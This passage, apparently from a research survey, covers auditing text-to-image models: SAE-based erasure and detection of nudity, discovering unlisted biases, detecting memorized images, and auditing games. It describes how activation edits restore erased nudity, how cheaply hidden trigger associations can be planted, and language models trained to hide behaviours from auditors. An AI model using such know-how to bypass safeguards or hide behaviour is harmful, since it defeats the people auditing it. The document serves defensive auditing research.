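Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, tried to change only the prompts that contain an unwanted concept. They trained an SAE on the text encoder and found the most active features for four keywords, including "nudity" and "erotic", then discarded any that were also active for a list of ordinary concepts. For example, if the keywords activate features 12, 40 and 77, and "person" also activates 12, the method discards 12, which may represent the human body in general, and keeps 40 and 77.

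To decide whether a prompt contains the concept, the method measures the squared difference between the prompt's encoding and the SAE's version of it, and compares the result with a threshold. The method is called "zero-shot" because it doesn't require training a separate classifier. In a demonstration, the difference clearly separated the names of 50 target celebrities from those of 100 other celebrities, as well as from 100 artistic styles and ordinary captions.

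Nudity is a harder test than celebrities because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it, whereas a celebrity's name appears in the prompt. Tian and colleagues checked the finished images for remaining nudity, and NudeNet detected only 18 body parts across all the I2P images. To prepare the SAE, they had added 10,000 captions with high scores for unsafe content to its training data.

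Like any SAE on the text encoder, both methods can also miss a nude that the image model draws for an innocent prompt, because the encoder's features may contain no sign of it.

### Removing nudity inside the image model

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on nudity using an SAE inside Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network. They trained the SAE on 30,000 captions of everyday photographs and added two prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", so that it could learn features for nudity. They then chose the features that were strongly active for those two prompts but inactive for a sample of the ordinary captions. They therefore specified the concept both when training the SAE and when selecting features.

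If the two prompts each appeared only once, they made up less than 0.01% of the training prompts. If the SAE learned nudity from so few examples, that would be encouraging for finding rare content. But the selected features might represent something more common, such as bare skin, which also appears in ordinary photographs of beaches and sport.

With SAeUron, NudeNet again made 18 detections on I2P. The table compares this with the original model and four methods that don't use an SAE. MACE trains a low-rank adaptor for each named concept, so it is similar to concept sliders. CPE adds a small module to the cross-attention layers for each concept. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the model, as ESD does, but also trains it against adversarial prompts. The last column leaves out detections of armpits, bellies, feet and male chests.

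| Method | All detections | Female breasts, buttocks and genitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 743 | 320 |
| ESD | 123 | 34 |
| MACE | 111 | 25 |
| CPE | 40 | 11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28 | 2 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 |
| Tian and colleagues | 18 | 13 |

More than half of the original model's 743 detections were armpits, bellies or feet, which also appear in pictures of people in swimwear or sandals. The total therefore exaggerates how much nudity the model produced and makes the two SAE methods look further ahead than they are. In the stricter column, they are close to CPE, and AdvUnlearn has the lowest count. But AdvUnlearn followed ordinary captions less well, with a CLIP score of 28.1 compared with 31.3 for the original model and 30.9 for SAeUron.

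The two SAE methods also differ in a way that the totals don't show. Ten of the 18 detections for Tian and colleagues' method were male genitals, compared with seven for the original model. A difference of three may be chance, but the method evidently didn't reduce this category. Its four keywords may describe female nudity better than male nudity, or the contrast step may have discarded a feature that the method needed.

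NudeNet can't distinguish a well-drawn clothed person from an image too damaged to show a recognisable person. This matters for SAeUron because Cassano and colleagues found that using its steering to erase objects damaged many images. Cywiński and Deja checked quality on ordinary captions and found little change, with an FID of 14.4 compared with 14.0. But SAeUron alters an activation only when a selected feature is unusually active, so it probably left most of those images almost unchanged. Quality matters more in the images where it suppressed nudity.

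### Safety directions at the bottleneck

In prompt-defined methods, too, the name may not cover all of the content. Li and colleagues tested two of their bottleneck vectors, one against sexual content and one against violence. They had learned both from images generated with instructions to avoid that content. They generated five images for each I2P prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a broader classifier of inappropriate images, flagged it.

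| I2P category | Original model | With both vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 34% | 18% |
| Hate | 41% | 29% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 23% |
| Self-harm | 44% | 28% |
| Sexual | 38% | 22% |
| Shocking | 51% | 36% |
| Violence | 44% | 30% |
| All prompts | 41% | 27% |

Results improved in all seven categories, although the vectors targeted only two. The categories overlap, since pictures of self-harm and pictures of violence may both contain blood. The vectors may also make pictures milder in general. A direction that covers more than the concept it is named for could help an auditor catch content slightly outside their list, but would also make each alarm harder to interpret.

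Li and colleagues first tried to learn a single vector for "safety" but found this difficult. Adding vectors for abstract concepts such as hate made the images safer but reduced their quality more. Cywiński and Deja also report that SAeUron has trouble with abstract concepts that have no distinct appearance. Hate may depend on a symbol, a caricature or the relationship between two people, so a single direction or a few features may not cover it. Good results on nudity are therefore weak evidence of how well either method finds other unsafe content.

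The bottleneck vectors also worked alongside other safety methods. With Schramowski and colleagues' guidance alone, 20% of images were inappropriate, and adding the vectors reduced this to 16%. In the sexual category, the share fell from 15% to 9%. An auditor can check an existing safeguard by comparing its images with and without the vectors, because images that change substantially may contain something the safeguard missed.

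These percentages aren't comparable with the detection counts, which cover only nudity and count body parts instead of images. Kim and Ghadiyaram compare several methods more directly by applying them to the same prompts and counting the images that contain nudity.

| Method | Nudity on I2P | Average on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8% | 87.1% |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% |
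| Li and colleagues' vector | 3.77% | 57.1% |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.7% |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% |

Concept Steerers did best on I2P, but it had been trained on the test prompts. MACE did best on the adversarial prompts, though its pictures matched ordinary captions less well (a CLIP score of 28.7, compared with 30.8). MACE and Li and colleagues' vector are the two methods that act inside the image model without an SAE, and their results on the adversarial prompts differ much more than those of MACE and Concept Steerers. This evidence suggests that the specific method matters more than whether it uses an SAE.

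### What low counts can miss

A model that produces almost no nudity on I2P may still be able to draw it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAE-Audit, a test for people with full access to a model. It checks whether changing the model's internal activations can bring back a concept that an erasure method seemed to have removed. The test leaves the prompts and the model's weights unchanged, and includes only cases in which the erased model had suppressed the concept.

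For nudity, the audit covered five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the concept erased. A detector found nudity in 48% to 77% of the images generated with the audit's changes, compared with at most 6% for random changes and 91% for the original model. MACE, which did well on adversarial prompts, had the highest rate of the five. Resistance to adversarial prompts evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to changes inside the network, so an auditor who tests only prompts can miss this weakness.

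Shi and colleagues chose the SAE features using pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, much as a concept slider does. SAE-Audit therefore combines the two approaches, and nudity was a known concept from the start. The SAE did seem to help, because the selected features restored nudity in 66% of cases on average, compared with 18% for a direction calculated from the same prompt pairs without an SAE. That direction did better for artistic styles, so the SAE's advantage depends on the concept.

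The results need some caution. Shi and colleagues call the main experiment exploratory, and the rates for each model come from the better of two versions of the audit. They had also looked at some of the test results before settling on the method. In a later test with new images, one erased model produced cats in 15% of cases, compared with 76% for the same erasure method in the main experiment. Human raters checked only a sample of the cat images. The detector can also respond to fragments or textures, so a positive result doesn't always mean the image contains a recognisable picture of the concept.

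The audit uses information from the original model, so recovering nudity doesn't establish how much information about it the erased model retains. The recovery does show that a low nudity count under ordinary prompts isn't enough to conclude that the concept is gone.

### A single feature as a nudity detector

An auditor mostly needs to detect nudity rather than remove it. *D-Scope* describes the clearest test of an SAE feature as a detector. The test used nude and non-nude versions of prompts for 40 scenes, and SANA-Sprint generated two images from each version. *D-Scope* used 20 scenes to choose the feature and the other 20 to test it, so the feature couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

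People then labelled each picture by what it showed, whatever the prompt had requested. After removing unclear cases, the researchers had 77 images for choosing the feature, of which 35 showed nudity. They scored each feature $i$ on each image by averaging its 16 highest activations among the 1,024 positions:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{p \in \text{top }16} z_{p,i}$$

They calculated how well this score separated the two groups for each of the 18,432 features and kept the best, feature 4867. With so many features tried on 77 images, one could easily separate the groups well by chance, so the separate test set matters.

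The test set had 118 images, again with 35 that showed nudity. Forty of the others were "hard negatives", meaning safe pictures that a poor detector might flag, such as those of swimwear, sports clothing, bare limbs and close-up faces. Feature 4867 had an AUROC of 0.980 on the whole set. Averaging over anywhere from four positions to all 1,024, instead of 16, selected the same feature and gave almost the same AUROC.

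*D-Scope* gives no separate score for the hard negatives, but the overall result limits how badly the feature could have done on them. The 35 nude and 83 safe images form 2,905 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.980 means the feature ranked about 58 of them in the wrong order. Even if all 58 involved a hard negative, the feature would still have ranked the nude image higher in about 96% of the 1,400 pairs that include one. It therefore wasn't responding only to bare arms or swimwear.

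This result is much better than what *CASL* found for single features of facial attributes, though nudity is probably easier to detect because it can cover a large part of a picture. The prompts also made the test easier by openly asking for nudity. The feature could have responded partly to the prompt's influence on the activations, not just to what the model was drawing. Prompts like those in I2P, which lead to nudity without requesting it, would better test how well the feature detects unexpected content.

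The test doesn't compare the feature with NudeNet on the finished image or with a simple classifier on the original activations, so it can't show whether the SAE improves detection. One advantage of the feature is that a person can see where in the picture it is active and check whether that makes sense.

### False alarms when unsafe images are rare

An AUROC doesn't tell an auditor how many alarms will be correct, because that depends on how common unsafe images are. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is unsafe, and that a detector catches 90% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. (These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any detector.) Out of a million images:

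- 100 are unsafe, and the detector flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are safe, and it flags 49,995 of them

Only 90 of the 50,085 flagged images, about 0.2%, are unsafe. A reviewer would have to look at more than 550 flagged images, on average, to find an unsafe one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%.

The same detector would look far better on I2P. If 17.8% of the images were unsafe, as with the original model in Kim and Ghadiyaram's test, about 80% of its flags would be correct. The improvement would come entirely from the prompts, which make unsafe images nearly 1,800 times as common. In the test of feature 4867, about 30% of the images showed nudity, so that result is weak evidence of how well the feature would work in ordinary use.

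A test of that size couldn't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough anyway. Even if a detector flagged none of the 83 safe images, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would require testing more than 33,000 safe images with no false alarms.

Other detectors work during generation without an SAE or a concept direction. One from 2025 uses the noise that the diffusion model predicts and has an average accuracy of 92.45% over seven categories of unsafe content. *FlowGuard* (2026) is another. These detectors are a natural baseline for the SAE methods because they can also flag an image before it is finished. However, the noise detector's accuracy of 92.45% can't be compared directly with feature 4867's AUROC of 0.980, because they are different metrics measured on different images.

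Rare content is a problem for these detectors too. If the noise detector made errors equally often on safe and unsafe images, it would wrongly flag about 7.5% of safe ones. If 1 image in 10,000 were unsafe, only about 0.1% of the detector's flags would be correct. Someone also has to choose the categories first, whether the detector uses predicted noise or SAE features.

Flags can still save an auditor time. In the example with 5% false alarms, unsafe images are 18 times as common among the flagged images as in the full set. Applying a second detector with the same error rates to only the flagged images would raise the share of correct flags to about 3% if the two detectors' errors were independent. An SAE feature and an image classifier might work as such a pair, since they use different information. But both might wrongly flag a picture of someone in a flesh-coloured swimsuit, and the second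 check would help less if they shared mistakes like this.

### Noticing an unsafe feature without asking for it

All six studies used prompts, keywords or labels to choose the unsafe feature or direction. They show that a method can find, detect or suppress nudity after someone names it, which is useful, but a prompt-defined direction does this too. None of the studies shows an SAE revealing unsafe imagery to someone who hadn't already specified it.

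Feature 4867 comes closest to showing that unprompted discovery is possible. The researchers used labels to find it, but they found it in an SAE they had trained for editing everyday attributes. An auditor with time to go through that SAE's 18,432 features could in principle have found it without labels, by recognising it from the image patches that activate it most.

Even then, the auditor would need images that make the feature's meaning clear. The researchers deliberately generated nude images to find and test this feature. With only ordinary prompts, its strongest activations might come from swimwear, bare arms or faces. An auditor could reasonably label it "skin" and not investigate further.

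## Finding content nobody listed

An auditor with no category in mind can't use a word like "naked" to pick out a feature, or label a set of test images. They still need some idea of what is normal, because an image is unexpected only compared with something else. Researchers have compared a model's images with real photographs, with other images from the same prompt, and with a language model's list of ways to picture a prompt. What each method can find depends largely on which comparison it uses.

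### Comparing generated images with real ones

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that image models draw too often or too rarely. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection used in training all four models they studied: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Each model generated an image from every caption, so each real image had a generated counterpart.

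Their SAE analysed the finished pictures, not the generators' activations. DINOv2, a separate network for analysing images, turned each picture into a vector, and an SAE with 32,000 features broke the vector into concepts. If $z_k(x)$ is the activation of concept $k$ on a real image and $z_k(x')$ its activation on a generated one, the concept's score is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[z_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[z_k(x)]\big)$$

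where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept "exaggerated" if it scores above 0.9 and "suppressed" if it scores below 0.1.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, which all four models failed to reproduce. Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. The exaggerated concepts included wood textures, palm trees and heavy shadows under animals. Suppression was more common than exaggeration in every model.

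None of this is dangerous, but finding it is discovery in the strict sense because nobody had listed bird feeders beforehand. The missing items are especially useful to know about, since someone scrolling through generated pictures might notice too many palm trees but probably wouldn't notice that DVD discs were missing.

The results for one model predicted those for another well only when the two were closely related. Scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with those for version 2.1, but only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the comparison for each new model. The comparison can also track changes to a single model. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on human preferences produced images whose concepts were generally closer to those in the real photographs.

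### What the comparison can and can't see

An SAE that reads only finished images can be used on a model whose weights are secret. It also uses the same dictionary for every model, so the scores are directly comparable, whereas SAEs trained on the generators' own activations would have different features for each model. However, it can't show when a concept entered a picture, and it misses anything the model represents internally but doesn't draw.

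Bohacek and colleagues also addressed the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in ordinary SAEs. They required each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real training vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This keeps the directions close to the data and makes them depend less on the random seed. But this constraint may also make the dictionary worse at describing generated content that is unlike any of the SAE's training images.

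More seriously for safety, using real photographs as the standard can hide harmful associations. If a model reproduces one exactly as often as it appears in the reference images, the score is 0.5 and nothing looks wrong. The link between Japan and nudity that Schramowski and colleagues measured might be an example, since earlier work traced it to the training data. The score also averages over all captions, so an association confined to a few of them has little effect. The researchers' web tool partly compensates for this by listing which concepts tend to occur together.

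Rare content is again difficult to find. Suppose a disturbing object appears in 1% of generated images and no real ones, with an activation of 20 wherever it appears. The difference in averages is 0.2 and the score is 0.55, barely above the neutral value of 0.5. Reaching 0.9 requires a difference of about 2.2, or an activation of 220 in those images. Bird feeders are presumably rare too, so the published results may use a different scale from the printed formula (the histograms put the neutral point at 0). A ranking would be more useful to an auditor than the fixed thresholds, but a concept with a small difference in averages could still rank too low among 32,000 concepts to be noticed.

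Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 images may not cover rare concepts or combinations, and that the method misses whatever DINOv2 and the SAE represent poorly. They also examined individual pairs of images, and some of the closest matches were copied templates.

### Ranking a generator's own features by rarity

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, come closer to the question of what an SAE inside the generator can surface. They train one on the bottleneck activations for a chosen prompt, such as one for a doctor, and rank its features without labels. If feature $i$ is active in a share $\nu_i$ of the images, its score is

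$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i)$$

Here $d_i$ measures how unusual the feature's images are. It is the cosine distance between their activation-weighted average CLIP vector and the average for all the prompt's images. Both $d_i$ and $\nu_i$ are rescaled from 0 to 1. For example, a feature for white coats with $\nu = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$ scores 0.02, while one for doctors in suits with $\nu = 0.05$ and $d = 0.7$ scores 0.67. A feature that responds to meaningless noise might have $\nu = 0.01$ and $d = 0.1$ and score 0.10, ranking well below the suits feature despite being rarer.

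Ranking features by how rarely they are active addresses a weakness of SliderSpace and SelfDebias, which also examine the images from one prompt but favour differences that are common among them. In a small controlled test, the least active features consistently matched the rare attributes the researchers had injected. On real models, Sreelatha and colleagues report finding rare attributes outside the usual categories of gender and race. They aimed to find under-represented groups, such as female doctors, and make them appear more often, but the same ranking could also reveal harmful content.

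The CLIP distance may not filter out noise as well as the example suggests. If a feature is active in only one image, its average CLIP vector is that image's vector, and a single ordinary image usually lies further from the overall average than the average of many ordinary images does. Very rare features therefore score high partly because they are rare. A feature for a small detail may score too low, because the detail barely changes the CLIP vector of the whole image.

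Sreelatha and colleagues also use only the broadest features. Their "Matryoshka" SAE learns to rebuild each activation under several limits on the number of active features, and they rank only the features that remain active under the tightest limit. Finer features often split a concept into parts, which makes the list longer and less reliable. But an injury or a small symbol might have a feature only at the finer levels, which the ranking leaves out. As with SliderSpace, the auditor must choose the prompt.

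### Searching over prompts

Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, automated the choice of prompt. Their method needs only the model's images and works as follows:

1. A language model writes 15 short prompts about everyday subjects.
2. The image model draws 15 pictures for each prompt, and the language model writes 15 more specific versions of the prompt. For "a photo of a doctor", these include "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a doctor in a clinic".
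3. CLIP compares every picture with every version, and the method keeps the five prompts whose pictures cover the versions worst.
4. The language model writes two variations on each of those five prompts and adds five new ones, and the process repeats.

A 25-round search generates about 5,600 images. The score that guides it has two parts. The first finds the best-matching image for each version of the prompt, and is low if some versions have no good match. The second finds the best-matching version for each image, and is low if some images match none of the versions. The method averages the two parts and divides by the mean similarity of all the pairs. A lower score means more bias.

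Suppose there are two versions, "male doctor" and "female doctor", and CLIP gives a similarity of 0.30 to a correct match and 0.22 to a wrong one. With one picture of each, the best match for every version and every picture is 0.30, and the mean similarity is 0.26, so the score is 0.30/0.26, or 1.15. If both pictures show men, the best match for "female doctor" is only 0.22, while each picture still has a match of 0.30. The lowest best match is then 0.22 among the versions and 0.30 among the pictures, which averages 0.26. The mean similarity is still 0.26, so the score falls to 1.00.

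The searches found that Flux Schnell always put a dog on grass for one prompt and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up for another. The most common kinds of bias concerned the setting rather than the people. In a study with 30 responses to each comparison, the majority judged the prompts from the search more biased than random ones in 36 of 40 comparisons.

This works without access to the model's internals because an association is a pattern in the model's images. Someone who generates enough images from the right prompt sees both parts of the association together, even if an SAE would split them between two features that each look ordinary.

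The search starts from everyday scenes, and a language model writing about tools, food and professions may never produce the prompt "Japanese body". Even with the right prompt, the content has to be common to be detected. Each part of the score uses the fourth-lowest of 15 matches, so three strange pictures out of 15 would hardly affect it. Cohen and colleagues also note that the range of variation the language model treats as normal may be biased, and that the method can't detect differences that CLIP is insensitive to.

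### Do proposed categories miss much?

OpenBias, an earlier method by D'Incà and colleagues, has a language model read captions and propose biases, such as a person's gender. A second model then checks each proposal by answering questions about the images. Nobody has to write a list of biases by hand, but the method can find only those the language model proposes.

Cohen and colleagues show how this can fail with the prompt "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it". OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, which made no sense when the images showed no person. MineTheGap's unmatched versions of the prompt pointed to missing locations and to whether a child was present.

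MineTheGap's numerical comparison with OpenBias is less convincing. The paper ranked 40 professions by how biased Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits were and compared the ranking with the gender imbalance in US employment statistics. MineTheGap's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the statistics, against 0.64 for OpenBias. With only 40 professions, that difference could easily be chance. MineTheGap's correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when two other image encoders were used in place of CLIP. The researchers had also written the alternative versions from lists of genders and races, so this part of the evaluation tested for a known bias.

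A study with human experts gives better evidence that proposed categories miss things. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025), four experts in AI and ethics used a tool to explore images from Stable Diffusion 3. In the main task, they looked at 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, typed in any difference they noticed or suspected, and saw a quick estimate from CLIP. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they listed 24 concepts across this task and a similar one comparing Germany with Nigeria.

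The researchers then used TIBET, another automated system, to propose biases for the same prompts. Its proposals covered only half of the experts' concepts. TIBET suggested broad categories such as age and occupation but missed "happy" and "bright colours", probably because it proposes biases from the prompt before any image exists.

Some of the experts' findings were wrong. Eschner and colleagues generated new images for the concepts they could check with a face classifier. The images confirmed that Stable Diffusion 3 tends to draw men for "happy" and women for "beautiful" and "dark skin", but most of the experts' other suspected links to women failed the check. CLIP also sometimes misled people, for example by matching "black person" to a dark silhouette. Like SAE features, these suggestions need testing before anyone relies on them.

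The study is a useful baseline for any SAE. If a few people can notice unlisted associations in about an hour by looking at 100 pictures, an SAE has to find associations they would miss, or find the same ones sooner. It is most likely to improve on this baseline with rare content, which 100 pictures would probably not include.

### A known direction with unknown prompts

A direction for a known concept can also guide a search for prompts. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, have a language model write prompts that don't mention gender or race. At each word, the method generates images from the candidate prompts, and linear classifiers on the image model's activations estimate how strongly those images show a chosen attribute, such as being male. The search favours prompts $s$ with a high value of

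$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid s, i)\right)$$

The first term rewards natural wording, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards a high average probability of attribute $a$ over $K$ images.

Unlike MineTheGap, this method requires access to the model's internals, and someone must name the attribute. Its linear classifier scores an activation by its position along one direction, so the method belongs with the concept directions that people define. It discovers prompts that affect the named attribute. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated men in 58% of images for "artist", but in 79% when the prompt also included "focusing intently".

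The table gives the share of images that showed the chosen gender, after the researchers removed prompts that revealed the gender. The debiased versions are Stable Diffusion 1.5 with changes meant to balance its output. One has a fine-tuned text encoder, and the other adjusts SAE features during generation.

| Model and chosen gender | Language model alone | Language model told to use stereotypes | Guided search |
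|---|---|---|---|
| Original, male | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Original, female | 27% | 46% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned, male | 59% | 73% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned, female | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| SAE-adjusted, male | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| SAE-adjusted, female | 56% | 65% | 71% |

The guided search clearly outperformed asking a language model for stereotypes in searches for women in the original model and for men in the SAE-adjusted one. For the fine-tuned model, its lead was within the margin of error. The activations therefore help in some cases, but asking for common stereotypes already uncovers many of the same weaknesses.

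Plitsis and colleagues tested only gender, race and age. In principle, a direction for nudity could replace the one for gender and lead the search to innocuous prompts that produce nudes. The method wouldn't help with a category that nobody has named.

### Tests with planted content

To test fairly which method better surfaces unexpected content, researchers would hide something unusual in an image model and ask auditors to find it, giving some an SAE, others concept sliders, and others only the images. No such comparison seems to have been published, either for planted content or for content a model learned by itself. In each existing experiment with hidden content, the auditor starts with a large part of the answer.

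In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) planted associations in 17 versions of Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning each on 400 altered examples and 800 normal ones. A combination of ordinary words then triggered a detail the prompt hadn't requested. For example, prompts containing both "president" and "writing" produced a bald man in a red tie. Cai and colleagues report that planting such an association costs only $10 to $15.

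They then showed the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash a few pictures from each triggering prompt and asked what appeared unusually often. It identified the planted patterns with 91.6% accuracy. They didn't tell Gemini which detail to look for, but the pictures came from the right prompts, and people had already removed ambiguous ones. An auditor who had to find the trigger among millions of possible prompts would have a much harder task.

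*Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) also supplies the right prompt. Its six cases include the president in the red tie and a dark-skinned doctor. The search receives a prompt that leaves out the hidden concept and 500 images that show it. It then looks for ten tokens to add to the prompt that make its CLIP vector most similar to the images'. Midjourney made the images from prompts that named the concept openly, so no model had a planted association.

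A language model graded each recovered token 1 if it named the concept, 0.5 if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. The best of seven search methods averaged 0.088, equivalent to slightly less than one correct word in ten. One correct word can be enough to identify "female professor", but a reader who doesn't know the answer has to pick it out from nine others that may be unrelated. Some searches also raised CLIP similarity with unrelated tokens, so a high score didn't guarantee a useful description. Zheng and Fang therefore treat the results as suggestions for a person to check.

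Two other tests are easier because neither requires discovering a model's hidden content. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 320 models, each on one celebrity or cartoon character, and detected the added concept with over 90% accuracy. Their method compares the denoising errors of the fine-tuned model and its original, without generating images, but the auditor must name the celebrity or character first. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares ways of telling whether a given prompt contains a planted trigger, using 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts for each attack.

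The controlled test in *RAIGen* comes closest to a planted-content test of an SAE, but it doesn't measure whether an auditor would recognise the SAE's features or compare them with sliders. A planted trigger would also be harder for an SAE to find than a rare attribute of a known prompt, because the SAE's training captions might never set it off. For example, few of the captions that Surkov and colleagues used are likely to describe a president writing.

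### What audits of language models can add

Researchers have run the missing kind of test on language models. In an "auditing game", they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an investigator uncover it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other language models to write varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that performed well when tested alone didn't improve the agent's results.

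That last finding probably matters for image models too. Scores for individual SAE features don't measure whether an auditor would open the right feature and recognise what it represents, so someone has to test the whole process with an investigator who doesn't know the answer.

The ranking of tools is less likely to carry over to image models. Investigators can question a language model about its own behaviour, which is why *AuditBench* includes models trained not to confess, but they can't question Stable Diffusion. A person can also look over 50 pictures much faster than they can read 50 long answers, so inspecting the output may be a stronger method for image models.

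Results on planted behaviour may not apply to natural behaviour in either kind of model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers plant behaviours with narrow fine-tuning and results can vary greatly with how they do it. In *AuditBench*, too, the training method strongly affected how easy a model was to audit. Stable Diffusion's activations may represent a red tie learned from 400 altered examples differently from an association learned from millions of web captions.

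## Finding memorized training images

A memorized image is harder to search for than nudity because many prompts can produce nudity, while a copied film poster may appear for only one caption. Someone could calculate a direction from that caption and a reworded version that doesn't produce the copy, but they would already have to suspect the caption.

Naming the subject of the picture isn't enough either. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its makers banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid reproducing a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts could still produce the photograph.

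Most of the research uses 500 captions, published by Ryan Webster in 2023, that make Stable Diffusion copy training images. Some produce an exact match for a training image, while others produce a "template" copy, which keeps part of the original picture or its layout but changes details such as colours. Researchers usually measure copying with SSCD, a similarity score from a network built to recognise copied images.

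Not all 500 captions reliably cause copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) kept only those with an SSCD score above 0.7, which left 215 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 96 for version 2.0. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) also found captions that cause copying only from certain starting noise. A detector tested on all 500 may therefore be marked wrong for not flagging a caption that doesn't cause copying.

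### Would a sparse autoencoder learn a copy?

Surkov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 1.5 million prompts, with 256 positions per image, for a total of 384 million training vectors. If one prompt in a million makes the model reproduce a particular training image, copies of that image would supply an average of 384 of those vectors, with a 22% chance of supplying none.

Those 384 vectors contribute so little to the training loss that giving the copy its own feature would barely reduce it. If the SAE explained 80% of the variance everywhere else and none of it in the copy, the unexplained share would rise from 20% to 20.00008%. If the copy's vectors were ten times as long as usual, their squared errors would be 100 times as large, but the share would still rise only to about 20.01%. If the copy did get its own feature, that feature would have about a 96% chance of staying inactive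 long enough to count as dead.

The SAE also doesn't need a feature specific to the copy to reconstruct it well. A copied poster might activate features for posters, dark suits and red lettering, each in the right place. With 5,120 features and 10 active at a time, there are about $10^{30}$ possible combinations at a single position, so the SAE could reconstruct the copy accurately from features that all look ordinary.

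Theory suggests that the pictures most at risk of copying may also be the hardest for an SAE to learn. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, analysed an idealised model trained on $P$ images. If $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the probability that a random training image lies close to $x$, the expected number of close neighbours is

$$P\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

If each of a million training images has a 1 in 10,000 chance of closely resembling a given picture, that picture has about 100 neighbours, and the model can blend them into something new. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected number of neighbours is 0.1, so an isolated training image has nothing to blend with and the model reproduces it. In experiments with small photographs and celebrity faces, copying declined as the training set grew, but it lasted longest for the images least like the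 others. An SAE learns from recurring patterns, and these images share few patterns with other images.

SAEs are more promising for finding training images that appear many times. Models readily copy these images, and if many different prompts produce the same poster, it will appear in the SAE's input more often than in the example.

The only direct SAE evidence seems to come from Bohacek and colleagues, who applied an SAE to finished images. They looked for pairs in which the real image and the image generated from its caption had almost the same average concept scores. Some generated images repeated outlines of clothing or arrangements of objects, apparently from templates common in the training data. The copying showed up as a match across all the concepts rather than in any single feature, which fits the idea that a copy is a mixture of ordinary features.

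This evidence is only a handful of examples. Bohacek and colleagues don't report how many of the close matches were copies, and a close match could also mean the model followed a clear caption well. The comparison also requires the original image, and an auditor who has it can measure copying directly with SSCD. There doesn't seem to be a published SAE trained on a generator's own activations that isolates a memorized image.

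*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* splits each language model activation into the part an SAE rebuilds and the part it misses, then tests how well each part reveals whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. Detection was worse with the rebuilt part, and much of the lost evidence was in the part the SAE missed. A model can train on a document without copying it, but if image models behave similarly, someone who reads only SAE features could overlook evidence of memorization.

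### Measuring how strongly the prompt acts

Dedicated detectors look for signs of copying regardless of what the picture shows. The method from Wen and colleagues is the usual baseline. An ordinary image depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, but a memorized caption leads to the same picture from almost any noise. The prompt must therefore have an unusually strong effect, which they measure by averaging over $T$ denoising steps:

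$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big\|$$

The quantity $d$ is the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions, which the model already computes for classifier-free guidance. A high value of $d$ suggests copying.

The test used the 500 memorized captions and 2,000 other prompts. With one image and only the first denoising step, the method had an AUROC of 0.960, caught 76% of the memorized captions while wrongly flagging 1% of the other prompts, and took 0.2 seconds per prompt. With four images and ten steps, the AUROC rose to 0.998 and the method caught 98%. An older approach, which generates 16 images and checks how alike they are, had an AUROC of 0.934, caught 52%, and took about 40 seconds per prompt.

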